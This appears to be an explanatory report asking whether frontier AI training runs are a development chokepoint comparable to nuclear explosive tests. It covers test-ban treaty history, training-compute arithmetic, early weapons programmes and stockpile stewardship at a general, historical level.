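# Whether a frontier AI training run is a development chokepoint as a nuclear test was

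## Nuclear tests, AI training runs and four questions about a chokepoint

A chokepoint in a technology's development is a step that is hard to do without, so limiting it also limits the end product. Nuclear weapons tests have often looked like one, and between 1963 and 1996 governments negotiated three treaties to restrict them, partly to slow the arms race. Some proposals for restraining artificial intelligence (AI) would apply the same idea to training runs, the very large computations that produce the most capable AI models. Although the two activities look nothing alike, they might play the same part in development, and a treaty that limits training runs would depend on that.

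### Weapons, tests and three treaties

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, usually uranium or plutonium. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. If enough material is packed densely enough, each round of splitting sets off another at least as large, and the chain reaction sustains itself. In a bomb, the reaction grows, and within about a millionth of a second it releases as much energy as thousands of tons of conventional explosive. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off a larger release of energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei.

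An explosive test means setting off a nuclear device so that it releases energy from a self-sustaining chain reaction. Its yield is the energy released, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions so far, over half of them American.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory. It came into force on 10 October 1963 and has no end date. The short history printed with the text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* emphasizes public alarm about fallout. The treaty mostly dealt with fallout, and its parties continued testing underground.

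The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 binds only the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia), and forbids them to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) copy of the text, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), it entered into force only on 11 December 1990 and renews every five years unless one party gives notice. The delay mattered less than it might have because, as FAS also notes, both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit before ratifying the treaty. A cap on AI training runs would take the same form, allowing runs up to a set size and forbidding larger ones, and a draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, draws on the 1974 treaty.

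The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small, according to the text of its first article in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, all take this to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Experiments that don't produce one remain lawful.

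This third treaty is not in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in September 2026, but the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. The Arms Control Association lists nine whose ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. States have mostly behaved as though the treaty bound them anyway. North Korea is the only country known to have tested in this century, most recently in September 2017.

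That restraint is under strain. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though no American test had followed by late September 2026. The United States accuses Russia and China of conducting very small nuclear tests. Both deny it, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), and nobody has independently confirmed the accusation. Seismic data on the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 are inconclusive.

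### What a training run is, and how to measure one

A frontier AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to work out a reply. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. During a training run, the computer goes through an enormous body of text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates the model's prediction of the next token, compares it with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large run takes weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the model along the way so they can stop the run and resume it later.

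Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it broadly on as much data as they can usefully gather. In post-training, they adapt or strengthen it, for instance with examples of good answers or with problems whose solutions a program can check. Using the trained model is called inference and does not change its weights.

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

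training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the same as weights. The six comes from two passes through the model. The first pass makes a prediction and takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, which is two operations. The second works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as many, or four.

Take DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has about 671 billion parameters, but its design puts only about 37 billion of them to work on any one token. The training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

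6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times the correct figure. Even with the right inputs, the formula omits post-training, the extra arithmetic needed for long passages of text, and all earlier trial runs. It gives the size of one pretraining run to within a modest factor, which is accurate enough for most comparisons here.

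Inference needs only the first of the two passes, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 therefore takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, and the pretraining run took as much compute as about 44 billion such answers. Heavy use by millions of people still takes a significant amount of compute compared with training.

### What AI policy has borrowed from nuclear history

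People compare AI with nuclear technology for different reasons. Some want to develop AI faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a US congressional commission that recommended a programme like the wartime bomb project to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others want AI to be controlled. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) mentions the UN secretary-general's call for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes aren't used to make weapons.

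Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model. Others adapt the NPT or compare advanced chips to uranium, a comparison that fits enrichment better than testing. Hatz does not count how many works use each precedent, so the review does not establish that most of the 43 rely on these few, but the emphasis on inspectors and materials is clear.

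Test bans get little attention in the 43 works. Hatz's chapter names no test-ban treaty, and its examples of arms control are two missile treaties and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. At least one work, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), examines test bans as one of three kinds of nuclear agreement, but it focuses on how states catch a violator. About 300 sensor stations detect the waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces, and Baker finds no known major failure of that network. This and the other cases make Baker hopeful about verifying rules on large-scale AI training, provided that engineers first develop ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing secrets. Even a perfectly verified test ban could fail to slow a weapons programme, but Baker confines the study to verification and does not try to settle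 whether it would.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter post written with James McKeon, distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI writers tend to conflate. The IAEA inspects countries for civilian nuclear material being diverted to weapons. Arms control verification, which covers limits on testing, lets governments check that they are keeping their promises to each other. An international cap on training runs would also be a promise between governments, so limits on nuclear testing are its closest precedent. It is therefore a little odd that AI researchers have studied this precedent least.

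### Objections to the analogy

Klyman and Piliero grant that AI and nuclear weapons are alike in one important way. Both need scarce physical inputs, advanced chips for AI and enriched uranium or plutonium for weapons. But they think the differences matter more. Civil and military nuclear programmes diverge at identifiable points, such as enrichment to bomb grade, whereas the same AI system can help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Companies also dominate AI development, producing 51 notable models in 2023 while governments produced two. A released model is a file that anyone can copy, and further training can cheaply remove its safeguards.

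Gibbons worries more about who decides. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model, but the harm from the model comes later, when strangers use it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Panda and Chris LaRoche say that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve.

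Not all of these objections bear on chokepoints. Because AI is useful for nearly everything, a limit on training is expensive and unpopular, but a step can be costly to forbid and still be indispensable. The point about copying matters more. A state that learns how to build one warhead must still find plutonium for the next, while a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. A limit on new training runs does not affect weights already in circulation. The similarity that Klyman and Piliero concede is also less helpful than it seems, because it concerns inputs. Fissile material goes into every bomb, but a state that has tested a design need not repeat the test for each weapon it builds.

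Hatz replies to such critics that an analogy can supply vocabulary, widen the range of policies people will discuss, or help us learn why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but it doesn't justify any particular policy taken from it. Whoever has to decide on a training cap needs training runs to resemble nuclear tests in specific respects.

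### Four questions

*Is the step necessary, and for which end product?* The second part of the question causes most of the difficulty, because "nuclear weapon" covers both a crude fission bomb and a compact thermonuclear warhead that fits on a missile. A step might be optional for the first and close to essential for the second, so any answer about nuclear weapons in general will be wrong for some of them. Likewise, an AI model that matches last year's best is a different product from one that surpasses every existing model, and a developer who makes the first cheaply has not shown how to make the second.

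*How late does it come?* By the time a state can test a nuclear weapon, it has the material, a design and people who can put the device together. If it stops there, it still has an untested bomb. A limit on a late step leaves every earlier step lawful, so the fact that late steps are often conspicuous is not enough reason to put the limit there. With AI, it is easy to start counting from the wrong point. Pretraining comes early in the life of a model, before post-training and use, but late for a company starting from nothing, which first needs the chips, the data centre, the data and a good deal of experiment.

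*Can it be counted as a single event?* An explosion has a place, a time and a yield, although the dispute over very small tests shows that it becomes less clear-cut as the yield approaches zero. A training run can stop, resume and branch into several models. The DeepSeek-V3 figure makes training look like one event with one size, partly because of a choice about what to add up. Training can still be counted, however. Governments tax the sum of income received in many payments over a year, and a treaty could likewise add up all the computation behind a set of weights if its parties could agree on what to include.

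*What can replace the step, at what cost, and does the replacement depend on earlier instances of it?* The United States last tested in 1992 and has since maintained its warheads through simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection, a programme called stockpile stewardship. This programme depends on the earlier tests, because the laboratories had records of more than a thousand explosions to check their simulations against. A newcomer has no such records. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can be cheap, but it similarly depends on someone having already trained the other model.

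That dependence offers little comfort, because a ban on new tests or models would leave developers with the test data and models they already have. The dependence restrains people only if they can't get the earlier data or models, or if the substitute can't take them much further. Warhead data are secret, but the weights of many capable models are free to download.

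## Did building nuclear weapons require explosive tests?

The simplest nuclear weapons, which states tend to build first, did not require explosive tests. The United States bombed Hiroshima with a design it had never tested in a nuclear explosion. Tests were close to essential for the compact thermonuclear warheads that make up most of the largest arsenals today. The two kinds of weapon also differ in the timing of tests and the substitutes for them.

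### First weapons

During the Second World War, American scientists worked on two kinds of fission bomb. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and together they sustain a chain reaction. An implosion bomb uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core from all sides. This design is harder to get right, but it also works with plutonium. The first nuclear test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, was of an implosion bomb. Three weeks later the United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested one.

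The builders of the gun-type bomb do not seem to have worried much that it would fail. In *A step toward what?*, the Princeton physicist Zia Mian points to a report that a group of project scientists wrote in June 1945, a month before the New Mexico test. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before considering its use on a city. A dud would have ruined the demonstration, but according to Mian, the scientists never mentioned that possibility in the report.

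South Africa later built a small arsenal of the same type. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives a year-by-year account. The prime minister approved work on nuclear explosives in 1974, then officially for peaceful uses. By 1977 engineers had finished two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert and a full-scale device, but they had no enriched uranium for it. They planned a rehearsal without the uranium for that August and a real test for 1978. On 30 July 1977 a Soviet satellite discovered the site, and under international pressure South Africa covered the shafts with concrete and left.

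Outside pressure stopped South Africa from carrying out a nuclear test, but its weapons programme continued. By November 1979 the country had enriched enough uranium for one device. It had its first deliverable weapon in 1982 and six by the late 1980s. Instead of an explosive test, the engineers used calculations, firing trials with uranium that could not explode and, by one analyst's account, a laboratory experiment that briefly started a chain reaction. NTI, a US non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, estimates that each weapon had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, but no explosion ever confirmed this. South Africa dismantled all six weapons before international inspectors arrived.

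A possible test in September 1979 complicates this record. An American satellite detected a double flash near the southern tip of Africa that looked like a small nuclear explosion. A panel of scientists appointed by President Carter thought it probably wasn't one, while several US intelligence and weapons bodies thought it was. South Africa probably wasn't responsible, because it didn't have enough uranium for a device until two months later. President de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had never carried out a secret test.

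South Africa kept the option of testing, mainly as a political signal. Under a strategy from 1978, it would neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider privately telling the United States or another power that it had the bomb, and if no help came, it might detonate one underground. In 1988 engineers built a hangar over one of the old test shafts to check that the shaft was still usable.

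Pakistan's case goes further, because its bomb was an implosion design. Mian, drawing on a semi-official Pakistani history, dates the start of the design work to 1983. After years of "cold tests" without fissile material, the air force determined in 1995 that an F-16 fighter could drop the bomb. Pakistan conducted its first explosive test in May 1998, weeks after India tested, and Mian suspects that without the Indian tests it might never have done so. Because the history is semi-official, it may overstate the programme's success. The 1998 explosions also don't establish how well the 1995 bomb would have worked, since the same history describes most of the devices as a more advanced type.

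### What a newcomer could build with no testing at all

Individual cases might partly reflect luck, so a general technical judgement is better evidence. The most detailed public one is the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), by a committee of American experts. The committee concluded that any country "with a modest technical competence" could develop a gun-type bomb from laboratory measurements and firing trials with a dummy projectile. An implosion bomb requires more skill and many non-nuclear experiments. A capable state could still reproduce the Nagasaki bomb with some confidence, though it would be unsure of the exact yield. It might also build a much lighter bomb, with somewhat less confidence.

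Such a state could not improve on these designs without testing. Its bombs would stay heavy for the energy they released and would waste much of their nuclear material.

The committee's optimism about untested implosion bombs rests partly on better computers and declassified information. Bomb designers in 1944 had a calculator that could do three multiplications a second. American laboratories designed much of the later stockpile on mainframes that could do ten million operations a second, and a home computer in 2000 could do a billion. Governments have also declassified much that the first designers had to discover for themselves. A newcomer today also benefits from the test of July 1945, which showed that implosion works, whereas the gun-type bomb was developed without relying on any earlier nuclear explosion.

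Ten years later a follow-up study, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), concluded more firmly that a country with a modest industrial base and no testing experience "could confidently build and deploy" a simple fission weapon if it had enough fissile material. The committee considered the difficulty of getting that material at least as great a barrier as a test ban. South Africa's experience fits this view, since its test shafts were ready more than two years before its uranium was.

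### Why thermonuclear weapons took so many tests

A boosted fission weapon adds a small fusion reaction to get more energy out of the fission. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission bomb called the primary ignites a stage called the secondary.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it, largely because such a weapon would kill civilians on an enormous scale. The committee also saw no experiment "short of actual test" that would add much to its confidence that a given model would or wouldn't work. It thought more theoretical work would help but not be decisive, because conditions inside the device were so extreme and unfamiliar. Many tests might be necessary, it said,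 before anyone had a workable model or could be sure that none existed. It still gave a concerted effort better than even odds of producing the weapon within five years.

The forecast proved correct. In March 1954, less than four and a half years after the forecast, fallout from an American thermonuclear test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Designers can resolve most of the uncertainty about a gun-type bomb by studying how explosives and metals behave in a laboratory, without setting off a nuclear explosion. But in 1949 only a fission explosion could create the conditions in which a secondary has to work. A primary that falls short of its expected yield may also not ignite the secondary at all. For this reason the National Academy of Sciences held in 2002 that a state without proven primaries could not rely on a test at less than full yield.

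A compact weapon is harder to design because it has less room for extra explosive and nuclear material, which leaves little margin for error. Each new missile or aircraft also has its own limits on size and weight. Mian lists making warheads smaller and fitting them to new missiles and aircraft among the main purposes of American testing, along with reducing the fissile material in each weapon so that the same stock would make more weapons.

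The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) records 1,026 American tests between 1945 and 1992, and another 28 carried out jointly with Britain. Mian counts 890 of the 1,026, or 87 per cent, as work on weapon design. Others measured the effects of explosions on military equipment or checked that weapons were safe in accidents, and 27 explored peaceful uses. The United States had carried out only six of the tests when the advisory committee met in October 1949, and it already had a stock of fission bombs. The other 1,020 came later, though by no means all of them concerned thermonuclear weapons.

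The United States chose to carry out a thousand tests, but thermonuclear weapons require far fewer. By the Academy's count, Britain and China had each tested 45 times, and both have thermonuclear arsenals, although Britain had American help. A few dozen tests therefore seem to be enough. India claimed six tests, including a thermonuclear one, but the Academy reported substantial doubt about that claim. It judged that India could make essentially no progress towards a stockpile of thermonuclear weapons without further testing.

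An earlier study, the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), compared simple and advanced weapons by considering a world that had destroyed all its warheads. The committee estimated that in an emergency, the existing nuclear powers and probably a dozen or more other countries could make a dozen simple fission bombs in as little as a few months. Making a hundred lightweight thermonuclear weapons with modern safety devices might take several years, even for a country that had worked to maintain the necessary skills. The comparison is loose because the thermonuclear arsenal is about eight times as large and the committee did not separate testing time from manufacturing time.

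### What tests of different sizes teach

The 2002 and 2012 committees each described what a state could achieve by testing at various yields. The table below follows the 2012 committee's version. In a safety test, engineers check that a weapon won't produce a significant nuclear yield if its conventional explosive goes off by accident.

| Yield | Possible gain for a state with little test experience | Further gain for an experienced state | Could it hide the test? |
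|---|---|---|---|
| No self-sustaining chain reaction | Simple, bulky, inefficient fission weapons | Limited insight into boosted designs | No need, since the CTBT allows it |
| Under 1 ton | Practice with weapons physics | Safety tests; checks on some simple fission designs | Probably |
| 1 to 100 tons | Safety tests; modest work on simple fission designs | Fission weapons of very low yield | Perhaps, depending on the place |
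| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Better implosion designs | Proof that compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton work | Less likely, and only with special measures |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | A start on boosted weapons and, eventually, some low-yield thermonuclear ones | Full development of both | Unlikely |
| Over 10 kilotons | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of both | No |

The National Research Council warns that any such table oversimplifies, but the broad pattern is clear enough. A newcomer can build a basic bomb using only what is in the top row, none of which the CTBT forbids. Small tests then allow modest improvements. Developing boosted and thermonuclear weapons requires tests above about a kiloton, which is also roughly where tests become impractical to conceal. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons still allowed the two superpowers to do all of this.

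Advanced designs need a series of tests, which makes cheating even harder because the state has to hide every one. A state with a 90 per cent chance of hiding each test has an 81 per cent chance of hiding two, a 73 per cent chance of hiding three, and about a 35 per cent chance of hiding ten.

Experienced states can learn more from tiny explosions and are better at hiding them, but they already have advanced weapons. Newcomers would gain the most from secret tests but are the most likely to be caught. The National Academy of Sciences therefore concluded in 2002 that a test ban would keep nearly all the benefits of full compliance even if some states tested in secret. For advanced weapons, the step a state most needs is also very hard to hide. A treaty that limits a development step depends on that step being both needed and hard to hide, and not every step is.

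### A nuclear-armed world without a single test

Mian argues that no country needed to test in order to acquire nuclear weapons. If the United States had settled for gun-type bombs in 1945, it would have had no reason to hold the New Mexico test, and other countries could have taken the same route. Mian cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that the Soviet Union could have had a gun-type bomb by 1951 even if its physicists had never mastered implosion. If the US government had also followed its advisers in 1949 and not pursued the hydrogen bomb, the world might still have ended up with the same nuclear powers as today and thousands of warheads, probably none of them thermonuclear, without anyone ever testing. On this view, testing only made some programmes faster and some weapons smaller, and perhaps gave their owners more confidence.

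This argument is convincing about who could have had the bomb, but less so about how many bombs they would have had, and of what kind. A gun-type weapon needs considerably more uranium than an implosion weapon and cannot practically use plutonium. Enriching uranium is a large part of the effort in a first programme, so countries limited to gun-type bombs would have had fewer of them for the same money. Untested implosion bombs would have eased the shortage, but designers in the 1950s would have had to develop them without modern computers or half a century of declassified physics. Thousands of warheads might have been possible eventually, at a much higher cost.

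Without explosive tests, size would also have limited how countries could deliver nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than three times what a Scud, a very common short-range missile, can carry. South Africa's bombs were much smaller and lighter, but still needed a bomber to deliver them. Countries could still have destroyed cities, because aircraft, ships and trucks can carry almost any nuclear weapon, but they would have struggled to put several warheads on one long-range missile.

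Confidence is the hardest of these to weigh, because it depends on what a government wants the bomb for. Pakistan's air force was ready to fly with an untested bomb. The Soviet Union had a full description of the American implosion bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still tested its own version in 1949. Every country that openly declares a nuclear arsenal has tested at least once. The National Research Council expects inexperienced states to be the most likely to decide that even one large test is worthwhile. Governments evidently value tests highly, but that doesn't show that their bombs would have failed without them.

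Mian's imagined world differs from the real one most in having no hydrogen bombs. In 1949, the advisers expected a hydrogen bomb to have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing fission bombs. If a test ban could have prevented hydrogen bombs, it would have been one of the most valuable arms control agreements ever made, even though every nuclear power would still have had nuclear weapons.

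Two of those advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, came close to proposing one. In a separate statement attached to the General Advisory Committee's report, they suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought it "highly probable" that, even without inspectors, other countries could detect a programme once it was advanced enough to lead to a test. This was an early version of the idea that a test is a chokepoint, and it was sound for the weapon they had in mind.

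### The answers for each class of weapon

A state can build a gun-type bomb without an explosive test, and today it can probably build a simple implosion bomb without one too. To develop reliable boosted or thermonuclear weapons, it needs several tests, at yields other countries would be likely to notice.

Explosive tests come late in the development of both fission and thermonuclear weapons. A state first tests a fission bomb at the end of the work, so a test ban still leaves it with a bomb. Thermonuclear tests, however, are part of the design process, because engineers need the results of one test to design the next device. A ban therefore leaves a newcomer without a thermonuclear bomb worth deploying.

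Nuclear tests can be counted, but the total depends on the definition of a test. Under a 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, explosions within a tenth of a second of each other, inside a circle two kilometres across, count as one test. By this rule, the Soviet Union conducted 715 tests, which included 969 explosions. The U.S. Department of Energy still lists two simultaneous explosions of September 1982 as separate tests because it had announced them that way. It doesn't count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as tests because their purpose was to end the war, so its total omits the first proof that a gun-type bomb works. Definitions of the smallest experiments also differ, with the traditional American limit at the equivalent of 2 kilograms of explosive and the Russian one at 100. These differences matter little for the multi-kiloton explosions that advanced weapons require.

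Laboratory work can replace the explosive test of a simple bomb. Established nuclear powers can use simulation and subcritical experiments to maintain advanced designs close to those they have already tested. A newcomer's best hope of avoiding a test is to get a proven design from someone else. The National Academy of Sciences thought that a competent recipient might be able to reproduce one from sufficiently precise instructions, but that a change of material or technique could make it fail. The recipient would have to test the copy to be confident that it worked.

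People often date a country's bomb from its first test, and the NPT encourages this by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. By that standard, Pakistan got the bomb in 1998, three years after its air force could drop one, and South Africa never got it. A first test can also date a bomb too early. The device South Africa completed in 1979 was suitable for an underground demonstration but not for delivery, so a test that year would have made the country look like a working nuclear power three years before it was one. Judging a test ban by the number of first tests it prevents repeats the mistake. By that measure, the pressure on South Africa in 1977 was a complete success, even though the country went on to build deliverable weapons.

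## What weapon laboratories used in place of explosive tests

The United States has kept its thermonuclear warheads in service since 1992 through stockpile stewardship, and the other established nuclear powers use similar methods. Stewardship works well for warheads that resemble ones a country has already tested, but much less well for substantially new designs.

### How engineers assess a warhead without exploding it

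Warheads change in storage as plutonium decays, plastics turn brittle and metals corrode, so engineers regularly take some apart, measure the pieces and look for defects. In 2012 the National Research Council called this surveillance crucial, but warned that recent surveillance had not supplied the amounts and types of data that future assessments of ageing would need.

If engineers find small cracks in a warhead's conventional explosive, they study the stages of the warhead's explosion separately to learn whether it would still work.

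Weapon laboratories first test the implosion. In a hydrodynamic experiment, they set off real explosive around a mock core made of a metal that can't sustain a chain reaction. The experiment gets its name because the metal flows like a liquid under such pressure. The collapse takes millionths of a second, so they take pictures through the moving metal with a powerful X-ray machine, such as DARHT at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. This technique, called radiography, shows whether the core still collapses evenly.

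The substitute metal doesn't behave exactly like plutonium, however. Subcritical experiments use real plutonium, but in an amount or shape that makes each round of fission smaller than the last, so the reaction dies out. The National Research Council thought radiography and subcritical experiments could also reveal signs of ageing in plutonium cores.

Neither method reaches the temperatures of a nuclear explosion. At the National Ignition Facility in California, scientists use lasers to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until some of the fuel fuses. For an instant, the fuel is in conditions somewhat like those inside a thermonuclear weapon, which lets scientists test the physics in their computer models, though not any particular warhead.

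The engineers then put the new measurements into a computer model of the whole explosion. They check that the same model reproduces the yields and other readings from past tests of similar weapons. If it does, they have some reason to believe its prediction for the cracked warhead.

They still have to decide whether the predicted performance is good enough. For this they compare the warhead's safety margin with the uncertainty in the prediction:

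confidence ratio = (predicted performance − minimum needed) ÷ uncertainty

Suppose a secondary needs at least 6 kilotons from the primary to ignite, and the model predicts 9, give or take 1 (these numbers are invented). The ratio of margin to uncertainty is (9 − 6) ÷ 1, or 3. If ageing lowers the prediction to 8 and doubles the uncertainty, the ratio falls to (8 − 6) ÷ 2, or 1, and the primary might barely ignite the secondary. Engineers can raise the ratio by doing more experiments to reduce the uncertainty or by changing the warhead to increase the margin. According to the National Research Council, some American warheads have relatively high ratios and others relatively low ones.

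When a warhead needs work, the laboratories refurbish it in a life-extension programme. The council judged in 2012 that these programmes had gone satisfactorily without explosive tests, and that replacing or reusing nuclear components had also become a realistic option.

Laboratories have also used nuclear explosions too small to do much damage. During a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, American scientists realised that some warheads in production might not be safe in an accident. They ran 46 hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts but releases less energy than the conventional explosive around it. They began with very little fissile material and gradually added more. The largest nuclear release was equivalent to less than a hundredth of a pound of explosive. The Soviet Union ran around 90 such experiments and used them more in developing weapons than the United States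 did.

The CTBT bans hydronuclear experiments, but the United States has lost little by giving them up. Its laboratory leaders told the National Research Council that even if they could run such experiments, they would rather spend the money on modelling and on experiments the treaty allows.

### What the test ban permits

The US State Department's analysis of the CTBT holds that the treaty bans explosions, and not every release of nuclear energy. It gives examples of what states may still do, which the National Research Council lists:

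- computer modelling
- experiments with reactors that produce short bursts of neutrons
- experiments with pulsed-power machines, which release stored electrical energy almost instantly
- laser fusion and similar experiments
- research on the properties of materials, including explosives and fissile materials
- hydrodynamic experiments, including subcritical experiments with fissile material
- the operation of power reactors, research reactors and particle accelerators

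The list covers every stage of stewardship and sets no limit on computer speed or laser energy. The treaty therefore restrains weapons development only to the extent that these methods cannot replace an explosive test. As the methods improve, the ban restrains experienced nuclear powers less.

The State Department concludes that the treaty doesn't prohibit new types of nuclear weapons or improvements to old ones, although its preamble gives constraining the development of nuclear weapons as one of its purposes. Mian describes a 2015 American law that required the government to keep practising everything needed to design, build and certify new warheads, including prototypes and flight tests, without nuclear explosions. The programme apparently had no funding when Mian wrote in 2016.

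### Why old test data set the limit

The 2012 committee found that nuclear powers had maintained their weapons without explosive tests and could probably modify them "within the design range of their test experience". It expected them to lack confidence in modifications beyond that range.

A nuclear explosion is too complicated to calculate entirely from basic physics, so modellers approximate some processes and judge their approximations by how well the results match past tests. Two models might match every recorded test equally well and still predict different results for an unfamiliar design. Without an explosion, the designers may have no good way to tell which model is right. More computing power helps with calculations that were too slow before, but it can't supply missing measurements.

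According to the National Research Council, even Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they have tested. The United States would probably also need several such tests to finish the advanced concepts it studied during its years of testing but never turned into weapons, mainly because the military had no firm requirement for them.

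Critics once expected a test ban to do more damage to existing arsenals. Herbert York, the chief American negotiator in the test-ban talks of 1979 and 1980, recorded their arguments, which Mian quotes. The critics said that the United States would need occasional full-scale tests to be sure that old or rebuilt weapons worked, and that without tests the laboratories would lose their experts.

The first prediction now looks wrong. By 2012 stewardship had found and fixed significant problems in the stockpile, and the National Research Council judged the country better able to maintain its weapons without tests than the council's predecessors had expected ten years earlier. The worry about experts has held up better. Designers who joined a laboratory after 1992 have never seen an American warhead explode, and the council said its optimism depended on a competent workforce, as well as modern factories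 to replace plants that were in some cases fifty years old.

Nobody has exploded a refurbished warhead, which would be the most direct way to find out whether it works. The case for stewardship is strong, but it depends on many partial checks that agree with each other.

### New warheads since the last tests

France prepared for the end of testing while it could still test. In a 2008 white paper, which the National Research Council quotes, the government explained that it couldn't guarantee identical copies of its old warheads without nuclear tests. It therefore chose a "robust" design for its new air-launched missile, presumably one with enough margin to tolerate small differences in manufacture. France had validated the concept in its final series of tests, which began in 1995. It also invested in fast computers, an electron accelerator for taking X-ray images and a large laser facility.

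According to Mian, the French weapons establishment calls the result the first warhead in the world with safety and reliability "demonstrated through simulation". That may be true of the finished warhead, but explosive tests had already validated the concept behind it, so simulation replaced only the last test of the development programme.

Britain's 2013 review of alternatives to the Trident missile system, which Mian also cites, estimated that it would take 17 years to design, certify and produce a new warhead for a ballistic missile, assuming a fairly well-understood concept and American help with the non-nuclear parts. A cruise missile warhead would take about 24 years, from 2016 to 2040, with some risk of delay. An accelerated programme might be possible, but only at high risk and as a national priority. The 17 years include production, so they don't measure how much time explosive tests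 would save. Still, even with 45 tests behind it and a close alliance with the United States, Britain couldn't expect a new warhead quickly.

Russia also says it is developing new types of warhead. Mian takes such statements as evidence that the CTBT might not significantly constrain weapons development in any state. This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 committee's findings, but the disagreement is partly about the word "new". A warhead can be new to the arsenal and still stay close to tested designs, as the French one did. The committee thought Russia could probably field new low-yield battlefield weapons this way without further tests.

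Pakistan is the harder case. It has claimed only six tests, all in May 1998, and has since introduced cruise missiles and a short-range battlefield missile. The cruise missiles are much slimmer than its ballistic missiles, so their warheads are probably smaller. Mian finds it hard to believe that the battlefield weapons use the same explosives that Pakistan tested in 1998.

Pakistan evidently trusts its designers to go somewhat beyond what its six tests covered. Outsiders can't tell how far they have gone or how well the new warheads would work. Low-yield fission weapons are much less demanding than thermonuclear ones, so even a complete success wouldn't contradict the committee. But it would show that a government may accept less certainty than American laboratories do.

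### Testing in 2025 and 2026

In a social media post on 29 October 2025, President Trump told the Pentagon to begin testing "immediately". It was unclear what he meant. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for explosive tests. Russia had just announced trials of a new cruise missile and an underwater drone. Both are delivery systems, which the United States also tests regularly.

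Officials explained the order differently. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling "resuming testing" a responsible way to make sure the arsenal works. Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the planned tests as "system tests" of a weapon's other parts, with no nuclear explosion. By Wright's description, the order called for more of the testing the laboratories were already doing.

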